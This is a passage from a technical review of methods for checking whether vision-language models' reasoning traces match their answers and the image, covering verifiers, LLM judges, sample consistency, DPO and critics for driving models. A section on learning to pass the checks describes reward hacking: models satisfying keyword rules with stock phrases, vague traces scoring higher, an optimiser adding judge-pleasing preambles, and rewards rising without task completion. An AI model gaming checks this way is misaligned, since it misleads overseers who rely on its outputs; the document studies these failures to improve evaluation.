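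Zhong and colleagues tried to keep their translator from hiding errors in the reasoning. One call to a language model extracts the facts and constraints from the question alone, and a second call translates the reasoning. This should prevent the translator from leaving out a constraint that the reasoning violates. However, the translation prompt also instructs the model to add any assumptions that appear in the reasoning. If a solution wrongly assumes a frictionless slope, the verifier can end up checking the solution against a context that includes that assumption.

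They also had an LLM judge rate how accurately each translation reflected the original. The average rating was 7.72 out of 10 when the verifier's verdict was right and 7.55 when it was wrong. This difference is so small that the ratings would be of little use for spotting bad translations. A more reliable safeguard is to link every parsed entry to its original sentence and have people read a sample of the flagged passages.

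Required fields don't remove this problem entirely, because the model can make mistakes when it translates its own reasoning into them. But if it enters two conflicting accelerations, the contradiction is in its own output, so a second model can't have introduced it.

### Asking about the parts

In *TRACE*, Imani, Moon and colleagues (2025) used Llama 4 Maverick to break each question into smaller ones and record which depend on which, instead of grading the reasoning behind an answer. For the block on the slope, the smaller questions might ask for the angle, whether there is friction, and the component of gravity along the slope. A VLM answers these several times, then uses those answers to answer the main question without direct access to the image.

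The method measures how often the samples agree. For each sample j, it calculates the average agreement across the n smaller questions:

path consistency of sample j = (1/n) × Σᵢ (share of samples that give the same answer as j to question i)

Samples with correct final answers were more consistent. For GPT-4.1 on science and maths questions from MMMU-Pro, average consistency was 0.91 for samples with correct answers and 0.79 for the others. Imani and colleagues then selected samples with at least average consistency from questions on which the samples agreed well overall. About 73.7% of these were correct. Among samples with below-average consistency on questions with poor overall agreement, 80.5% were wrong. GPT-4.1 answered 54.3% of the questions correctly in the ordinary way, so consistency is a useful signal of correctness but far from a guarantee.

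The method can also suggest where a solution went wrong. In a sample with a wrong final answer, the paper calls the earliest answer that differs from the majority the "first failure step". In one geometry problem, a sample agreed with the majority on four smaller questions and then gave an angle as 130° where most samples had 80°. Its final answer was 65° instead of 25°.

By that definition, the first failure step can't locate an error when the final answer is correct, which is the case Bourigault most wants to find. Agreement between samples also can't be used to detect an error they all share, such as misreading the slope as 60°, because their consistency would still be perfect.

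The smaller questions also change the task, so a model may answer them correctly and still have used different reasoning, or none, on the original question. The composition failures that Wang and colleagues reported show this directly, since those models could read the values and add them but failed when asked for the sum.

Before filtering, answering through the smaller questions lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMMU-Pro from 54.3% to 48.2%, and Llama 4 Maverick's on another dataset from 79.9% to 70.9%. Imani and colleagues attribute the loss to questions that didn't capture everything needed from the image. They then dropped the sets of smaller questions that led to below-baseline accuracy, so the improvements they report afterward are weak evidence that the method helps models answer correctly.

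### How do these methods compare with a required schema?

The table applies each method to four errors in the slope problem. The entries follow from how the methods work, not from tests.

| Error | Trace, with rules and an LLM judge | Step judge with the image | Judge of conclusion against answer | Parsed steps | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass read as 3 kg, answer 4.9 | Only with a gold state | Yes, if it reads the mass correctly | No | No | If other samples read 2 kg |
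| Acceleration uphill, then speed gained downhill, answer 4.9 | Probably | No | No | Probably | Only if one asks for the direction |
| Reasoning gives 4.9, answer 8.5 | Probably | No | Probably | Probably | If other samples answer 4.9 |
| g cos θ used throughout, answer 8.5 | With the gold answer | No | No | If the LLM judge knows the right formula | If other samples use sine |

No method covers all four. The step judge is the only one that should catch the wrong mass without a gold state or a second sample. The judge doesn't depend on free-form text, though, so a tester could also give it the image and the entries in `state_0`, which would fill the largest gap in Bourigault's verifier.

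The schema helps little in detecting mismatches between the reasoning and the answer, because a judge can find most of them in ordinary prose with one call.

The schema's clearest advantage is at the transition, where Bourigault found the most failures. The judge that Uppaal and colleagues used doesn't evaluate reasoning steps, and the consistency judge checks only the conclusion. The parsers check intermediate steps, but their developers tested them only on text. The closest equivalent for images is the rubric judge that Jia and colleagues used in training, which checks intermediate results against a list. They had people rate 100 of the rubrics, which scored an average of 4.18 out of 5, but they don't report a similar check of the judge's verdicts on the reasoning.

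The methods also differ in the other ways that matter to someone choosing between them:

| | Required schema | Judge of free text | Parsed steps | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | Low, though names and directions still need matching | The judge may split or label steps wrongly | High, and easy to confuse with the model's own errors | Low, because the answers are short |
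| Extra model calls per item | One for the LLM judge | One | Two for translation plus one for many of the deductions, or over 100 for ARBOR | Several samples of four to six questions each |
| Dependence on a judge | High: 85% of failure labels came from the judge alone | Complete, except for yes-or-no contradictions | Partial, or none after parsing in ARBOR | None for measuring agreement, but a model writes the questions |
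| Effect on the model's reasoning | Can change answers and lower accuracy | None | None in ARBOR, some in VeryTrace | Replaces the original task |

ARBOR's high call count comes from its parser, which reads the steps in groups of 15 and labels each group five times. For 390 steps, this takes about 130 calls.

Zhong and colleagues told the model to write numbered steps, each with its premises, calculation, assumptions and any changes to the variables, even though VeryTrace is supposed to work on free-form reasoning. This format is a light schema and may itself hurt the model's performance, but they didn't measure that effect separately.

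ARBOR doesn't constrain the model's reasoning, but it still needs a schema. For each kind of puzzle, its developers had to specify the objects, the permitted relations and the effects of every action. Parsing moves this work from the prompt to the checker.

### What the studies compared on the same items

Uppaal and colleagues had four judges and two people grade the same 300 answers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, came close to Claude Sonnet 4, with a correlation of 0.66 against 0.69 for unfaithful steps. This kind of grading therefore doesn't require a closed model, though the older LLaVA-NeXT reached only 0.45. Li and colleagues compared ARBOR with simpler signals on the same reasoning, adjusting each signal to flag a similar amount of text.

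Zhong and colleagues replaced the program's checks with an LLM judge and kept the rest of their system the same. After up to five rounds of correction, the version with the program solved 27 of 30 competition problems and the version with only a judge solved 25. On 100 large planning problems, they solved 82 and 77, respectively. The program seems to help, but these figures measure how many problems the model eventually solved, not how many errors each version detected.

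None of these papers compares its method with a required schema on the same items. The closest comparison is between two sets of tests that both included Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In Bourigault's tests, 28% of the model's answers didn't match its trace. In Jia and colleagues' tests, 7.7% of its correct answers contradicted its free-form reasoning. The questions were different, and Bourigault's figure also includes wrong answers, which are more likely to conflict with the reasoning. The difference therefore doesn't show that the schema exposes or causes more errors.

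A fair comparison would need two experiments. The first would measure how well methods detect errors. A tester would take Bourigault's gold traces with planted errors, rewrite each as prose with the same error, and run every method that grades existing text on both versions, knowing where the errors are. The second would measure whether the format changes how often a model makes mistakes. The same VLM would answer the same questions once in free prose and once as a trace, and people would grade both descriptions against the image.

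## Can models be trained or selected to give traces that hold together?

Bourigault tried three ways to get better traces from the same models: asking for a revision, choosing the best of several attempts, and further training.

The model gets one chance to correct its trace, for which it is shown the question again and the verifier's error messages. Across the seven models, this raised the share of valid traces by two to four percentage points.

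For selection, the model writes k traces for the same question, where k is 4, 8 or 16, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. The verifier scores each trace, and the one with the most points wins:

| Result of the checks | Points |
|---|---|
| Valid schema | +1 |
| Valid initial state | +2 |
| Valid transition | +2 |
| Answer matches the trace | +2 |
| Each field on which the verifier abstains | +0.5 |
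| Each error label | −0.5 |

A trace that passes every check scores 7. A stricter version, which Bourigault calls the learned reranker, adds a score from the LLM judge. That score starts at 5 and drops by 1 for each error label, by 1.5 for a failed state or transition, and by 2 if the answer contradicts the trace. With k = 8, selection raised the share of valid traces by three to seven points, and larger values of k added little.

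Further training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the original model.

The program that plants errors made 3,200 such pairs from the 200 gold traces, 16 for each trace. In a pair for the block on the slope, gravity might point down in the preferred trace and up in the rejected one, with everything else the same. The text before the error is identical in both traces, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the training acts on the error and the text after it.

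Bourigault trained only Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way, on pairs from 120 of the scenes. Those scenes gave 1,920 pairs, but training excluded the ten held-out error types, so probably about 1,400 pairs remained. The table compares all the methods on this model.

| Method | Correct answer | Correct initial state | Correct transition | Answer matches trace | Hidden inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
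| Ordinary trace | 42% | 46% | 30% | 72% | 42% |
| One revision | 44% | 51% | 35% | 76% | 37% |
| Best of 8, rules only | 43% | 52% | 36% | 78% | 34% |
| Best of 8, learned reranker | 44% | 54% | 39% | 80% | 30% |
| DPO | 44% | 55% | 41% | 81% | 25% |

The answers hardly changed. The two-point difference is about five of the 244 questions, which could easily be chance. The traces changed more. With DPO, the share of questions with both a correct answer and a passing trace rose from about 24% to 33%. The fall in the hidden inconsistency rate from 42% to 25% is probably too large to be chance, but the fall to 37% after a revision could be chance.

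Selecting the best of eight traces raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share of valid traces by just three points, a surprisingly small gain. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of passing, 94% of questions would have at least one passing trace among the eight, and selection would pick it because only a trace that passes every check can score 7. Bourigault takes the gain as a sign that models already produce valid traces more often than their default output suggests. But if the same checks selected and graded the traces, this model's other attempts also failed on nearly all the questions where its ordinary trace failed.

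### Which results rest on independent labels?

A verifier that picks the traces and then grades them will report an improvement even if there is none. Suppose all of a model's traces are wrong, and the verifier mistakenly passes a random 10% of them. With eight attempts per question, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

The reported share of valid traces would rise from 10% to 57%, although every trace was still wrong.

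The figures for revision have the same weakness, because the model is given the problems the verifier flagged, and the verifier then checks whether they are gone. The learned reranker's lead over the rules (30% against 34%) would also be expected if the judge was used both to help choose the traces and to grade them. The result for the rules would be better evidence if the judge played no part in choosing the traces it graded, but, as with the main table, it isn't clear which version of the verifier did the grading.

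DPO is less circular because its training labels come from the program that planted the errors. But the 25% rate still comes from the verifier, and the human audit covered only traces from the seven original models. Training may have shifted the remaining errors to places where the verifier doesn't detect them. If the verifier's precision stayed the same, its recall would have to fall from the 78% in the audit to about 46% to explain the whole drop. That would be a large change, but a smaller one could explain part of the drop.

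Two of the measures, answer accuracy and preference accuracy on planted errors, don't depend on the verifier. Answer accuracy is scored against the gold answers and shows no sign that improving the traces made the answers less accurate. Preference accuracy is how often the model gives the gold trace a higher probability than a copy with a planted error, so guessing would score 50%. On held-out error types, DPO raised preference accuracy from 58% to 79%, close to the 84% it reached on the types used in training. This is the best evidence that the model learned something general about valid traces, but it measures how the model ranks two finished traces, not what it writes about a new image.

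Preference accuracy was 71% on the model's natural errors. Each of these pairs sets a trace from the model that the verifier had flagged against the gold trace for the same question, so the labels again depend on the verifier. The two traces can also differ in style, since one comes from a model and the other from a program or a dataset's annotations. The model could therefore have scored 71% by preferring the style of the gold traces it had trained on, although Bourigault takes the score as confirmation that it learned physical consistency. Style can't explain accuracy on planted errors, because both traces in those pairs come from the same source.

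A better test would have people grade mixed traces from before and after training without knowing which were which. It would also need questions about scenes outside the training set, since the tests of these methods drew partly on the generated scenes.

### Learning to pass the checks

None of the verifier's rules uses the image, so a model can satisfy them by changing its wording without describing the picture more accurately. It could write "Newton's second law" for every slope, which always passes the keyword check. It could also list no forces in `state_0`, which leaves no direction to compare with the transition, or no new variables in `state_1`, which leaves no number to compare with the answer.

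The scoring used for selection encourages vagueness, because a vague trace can score higher than a specific one that contains a mistake. A field on which the verifier abstains earns half a point, while a wrong field earns nothing and loses half a point for its label.

The planted errors have a related weakness, because many of them can be detected from the text alone. Gravity that points up is wrong in any picture, so a model can learn to reject it without using the image. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists guessing from language instead of using the image as a main way vision-language models exploit their rewards. Repeating the preference test without the images would show how much of the 79% depends on them.

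VAGEN's agents showed this kind of drift when they learned to write generic descriptions. On FrozenLake, the descriptions mentioned several directions at once. Wang and colleagues found that the effect was stronger with the training method that assigned credit to individual turns. That method also had the best overall score.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a cruder case, in which an automatic optimiser rewrote an agent's prompt so that every rationale began with a fixed preamble full of keywords that the judge rewarded. The score rose, though the preamble added no meaning. The judge had agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a VLM judged whether an agent had completed an assembly task. The rewards rose during training, but the agent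 never completed the task.

Using different judges for training and evaluation removes some of the circularity. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on spatial questions with reinforcement learning. When the reward covered only the answer and its format, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of outputs whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. They then set minimum scores for consistency and grounding, and gave more weight to whichever score fell below its minimum. Contradictions dropped to 1.7%, and accuracy reached 67.2%. A Qwen model judged the traces during training, and GPT-5.4 judged them afterwards.

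A consistency score can't detect a misread image, so Kancheti and colleagues also had the judge compare each sentence with the image. By this measure, 86.0% of visual claims were accurate on average, compared with 72.7% after answer-only training. Both rewards applied only to correct answers, because the model could otherwise have earned them with a coherent account of a wrong answer. The two judges may miss the same errors, but the model could not have learned GPT-5.4's particular scoring preferences.

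In *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026) score the reasoning without a judge. Their models draw a box around the object that a request implies, such as a bucket for someone who needs to hold soapy water. After training that rewarded only the box, 15.8% of the newly correct boxes came with reasoning about a different object, 2.4 times the earlier rate.

Their remedy keeps the model's reasoning, replaces its answer with the gold answer, and rewards the reasoning according to the probability the model then gives that answer. Reasoning that points to a chair should make a box around the bucket less likely. The full method also adds a second reward that ties this score to the model's own box, and selects useful training examples. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised accuracy on their main test by 4.8 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 2.1 points for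 a 7-billion-parameter one. The model still has the image, though, so it may give the gold answer a high probability regardless of its reasoning.

### Pinocchio, a critic for driving models

Foutter and colleagues first checked whether better driving brings better reasoning. For 200 scenes, an annotator compared the explanations that Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving model, gave before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers separately measured how far each planned path was from an expert's. The paths often improved even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. This shows that training can improve the path without improving the explanation, though one annotator and 200 scenes, divided into six categories, can't establish that reasoning and driving are unrelated.

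They therefore trained the critic mentioned earlier, Pinocchio, to judge whether each of the five pairs in a driving trace agrees. Its 40,000 training examples came in equal parts from four sources:

- reference annotations by Gemini 3.1 Pro
- the planner's own outputs
- traces with one field swapped in from another scene
- traces into which Gemini had written a contradiction

Gemini then labelled every pair. On a sample of 100 traces, it agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87–95% of the time, depending on the pair. Pinocchio, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 78–94% on new examples. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent pairs.

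The planner's reward during reinforcement learning combined three terms:

reward = −(average distance from the expert's path) + Σ log P(pair is consistent) + (format score)

The sum covers the five pairs, and one clear contradiction can outweigh four good pairs because the logarithm of a probability near zero is a large negative number. The table has the results on about 20,000 German scenes, with Gemini as the judge.

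| Reward | Distance from expert's path | All five pairs agree | Description fits images | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Path only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| General VLM judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Path and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

The planner trained with Pinocchio gave fully consistent traces 18 percentage points more often than the one trained on the path alone, and 4 points more often than the one trained with a general VLM judge. Its average error was about 4% larger than the path-only planner's.

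Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training data and also graded these results, so the planner may partly have learned what Gemini accepts. The human check of Gemini used traces from before this training. Training with the general judge, which compared each trace with a reference, produced a planner that described the scene more accurately. Foutter and colleagues note that Pinocchio is least accurate on the pairs that depend on the image, and suggest that the planner acquired this weakness through Pinocchio's reward.

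### Changing the scene

Foutter and colleagues also tested the planners on 66 German scenes that they had Gemini edit to add a hazard, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each planner's outputs on the original and edited scenes.

| Planner | Reasoning responds | Path responds | Both respond consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path and Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
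| General VLM judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Path only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

This kind of test gives stronger evidence than the critic's score. The critic scores one output at a time, so a planner can raise its score with stock phrases that suit most roads and paths. In this test, the planner has to respond to a change in the picture. If a cyclist falls into the road, the text should mention the cyclist and the car should brake or steer away. Stock phrases would be the same in both versions of the scene, so they would count as no response.

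The result is weak. In the last column, the planner trained with Pinocchio has a rate 1.6 times that of Alpamayo, but this is a difference between about five scenes and three. If that planner's text and path had responded independently, both would have responded in about four scenes by chance. Even a large effect wouldn't show that the text steered the car, because the hazard could have changed the text and the path separately. Gemini was again the judge, and this time it had also drawn the hazards.

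A similar test would be easier with Bourigault's generated scenes. The program that draws a 30° slope can redraw it at 45°. A model that reads the diagram should then change the angle in `state_0`, the acceleration in `state_1` and the answer. Both versions have gold values, so a program could grade the result without an LLM judge.

### Training on reasoning that affected the answer

*Be Faithful When Response* uses the deletion test mentioned earlier to choose training examples. A VLM answers 137,568 questions from six benchmarks and writes out its reasoning, and the researchers keep the 121,866 cases with correct answers. They divide each trace into four kinds of unit: image content, required outside knowledge, intermediate inferences, and the final prediction. They then delete one unit at a time, give the VLM the remaining units, the image and the question, and check whether its answer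 becomes wrong.

A trace is kept only if deleting some part of it makes the answer wrong. Another VLM must also give it full marks for its use of visual evidence, the causal role of its units, the absence of contradictions and overall faithfulness. This filtering left 60,000 traces for fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-2B on 20,000 traces raised its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 70.9% to 79.0%. Using 40,000 or 60,000 traces brought no further gain. Reinforcement learning alone raised the original model's average only to 71.1%, but it raised the average of the model fine-tuned on 20,000 traces to 79.5%.

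These results don't show that the filtering helped, because the paper doesn't compare them with results from the same number of unfiltered traces. Training on similar questions might have produced much of the gain. The paper also claims that visually unsupported reasoning decreased, but it measures accuracy and reward, not the faithfulness of the trained model's traces.

The deletion test shows that the VLM relied on a piece of text, but fine-tuning teaches the new model only to write similar text. The new model could copy the wording and still get its answers another way. Repeating the deletion test on the new model would show whether it also relies on what it writes.

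### Inferring the action from the change

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a backward check to VAGEN's method, in which an agent describes the current scene and predicts the next one. After each action, the agent in *Beyond Prediction* describes the new scene and then infers which action would explain the change. The paper calls this retrospective world modelling.

The agent gives each possible action a score from −5 to 5, and the reward compares the action it took with the strongest alternative:

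reward = (score of the action taken − highest score of any other action) / 10

Suppose the agent moved right but then scores up, down, left and right as −1, −5, 5 and −5. The reward is (−5 − 5) / 10 = −1, the lowest possible value. Training adds a small multiple of this value to the reward for completing the task.

The table compares success rates for Qwen2.5-VL-3B with and without the backward step. In the last two columns, both methods also use an LLM judge and assign credit to individual turns.

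| Task | VAGEN | With backward step | VAGEN with judge | Backward step and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| FrozenLake | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Home | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Robot arm | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Overall | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The gains are large, but they depend on how well Liu and colleagues reproduced VAGEN. With the same base model, the original VAGEN paper reported 0.61 on Sokoban and 0.71 on FrozenLake, close to what Liu and colleagues got with the backward step. Different limits on moves and turns might explain the gap between the original and reproduced VAGEN scores.

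The reward's contribution is also unclear. The paper lists the simpler version, in the second column of scores, as having no backward reward, but that version's Sokoban score of 0.58 also appears as the best result in a test of different weights for the reward. Some of the improvement may come simply from having the agent write down the inference.

The reward also failed in two ways. When the agent could see its earlier actions, it could copy the last one instead of inferring it, and the gain disappeared (0.39 on Sokoban and 0.40 on FrozenLake). The final method therefore infers the action only from the two descriptions. When the reward had too much weight, the agent still explained its moves well enough to keep the reward high, but its success on Sokoban fell from 0.58 to 0.29.

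A checker could apply the same idea to a state-transition trace by hiding the `transition` field and asking a model what change leads from `state_0` to `state_1`. If a block starts at rest and gains speed downhill, the model should answer that it accelerated downhill, which would expose a trace that says it accelerated uphill. But some changes have more than one possible cause. Liu and colleagues found the same problem when an agent made several moves between images.

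The check would also be weaker than it is for an agent, which receives a new image showing the real result after each move. In Bourigault's traces, `state_1` is usually the model's own prediction, so a model that misunderstands the physics can write a wrong transition and a wrong result that are fully consistent with each other.
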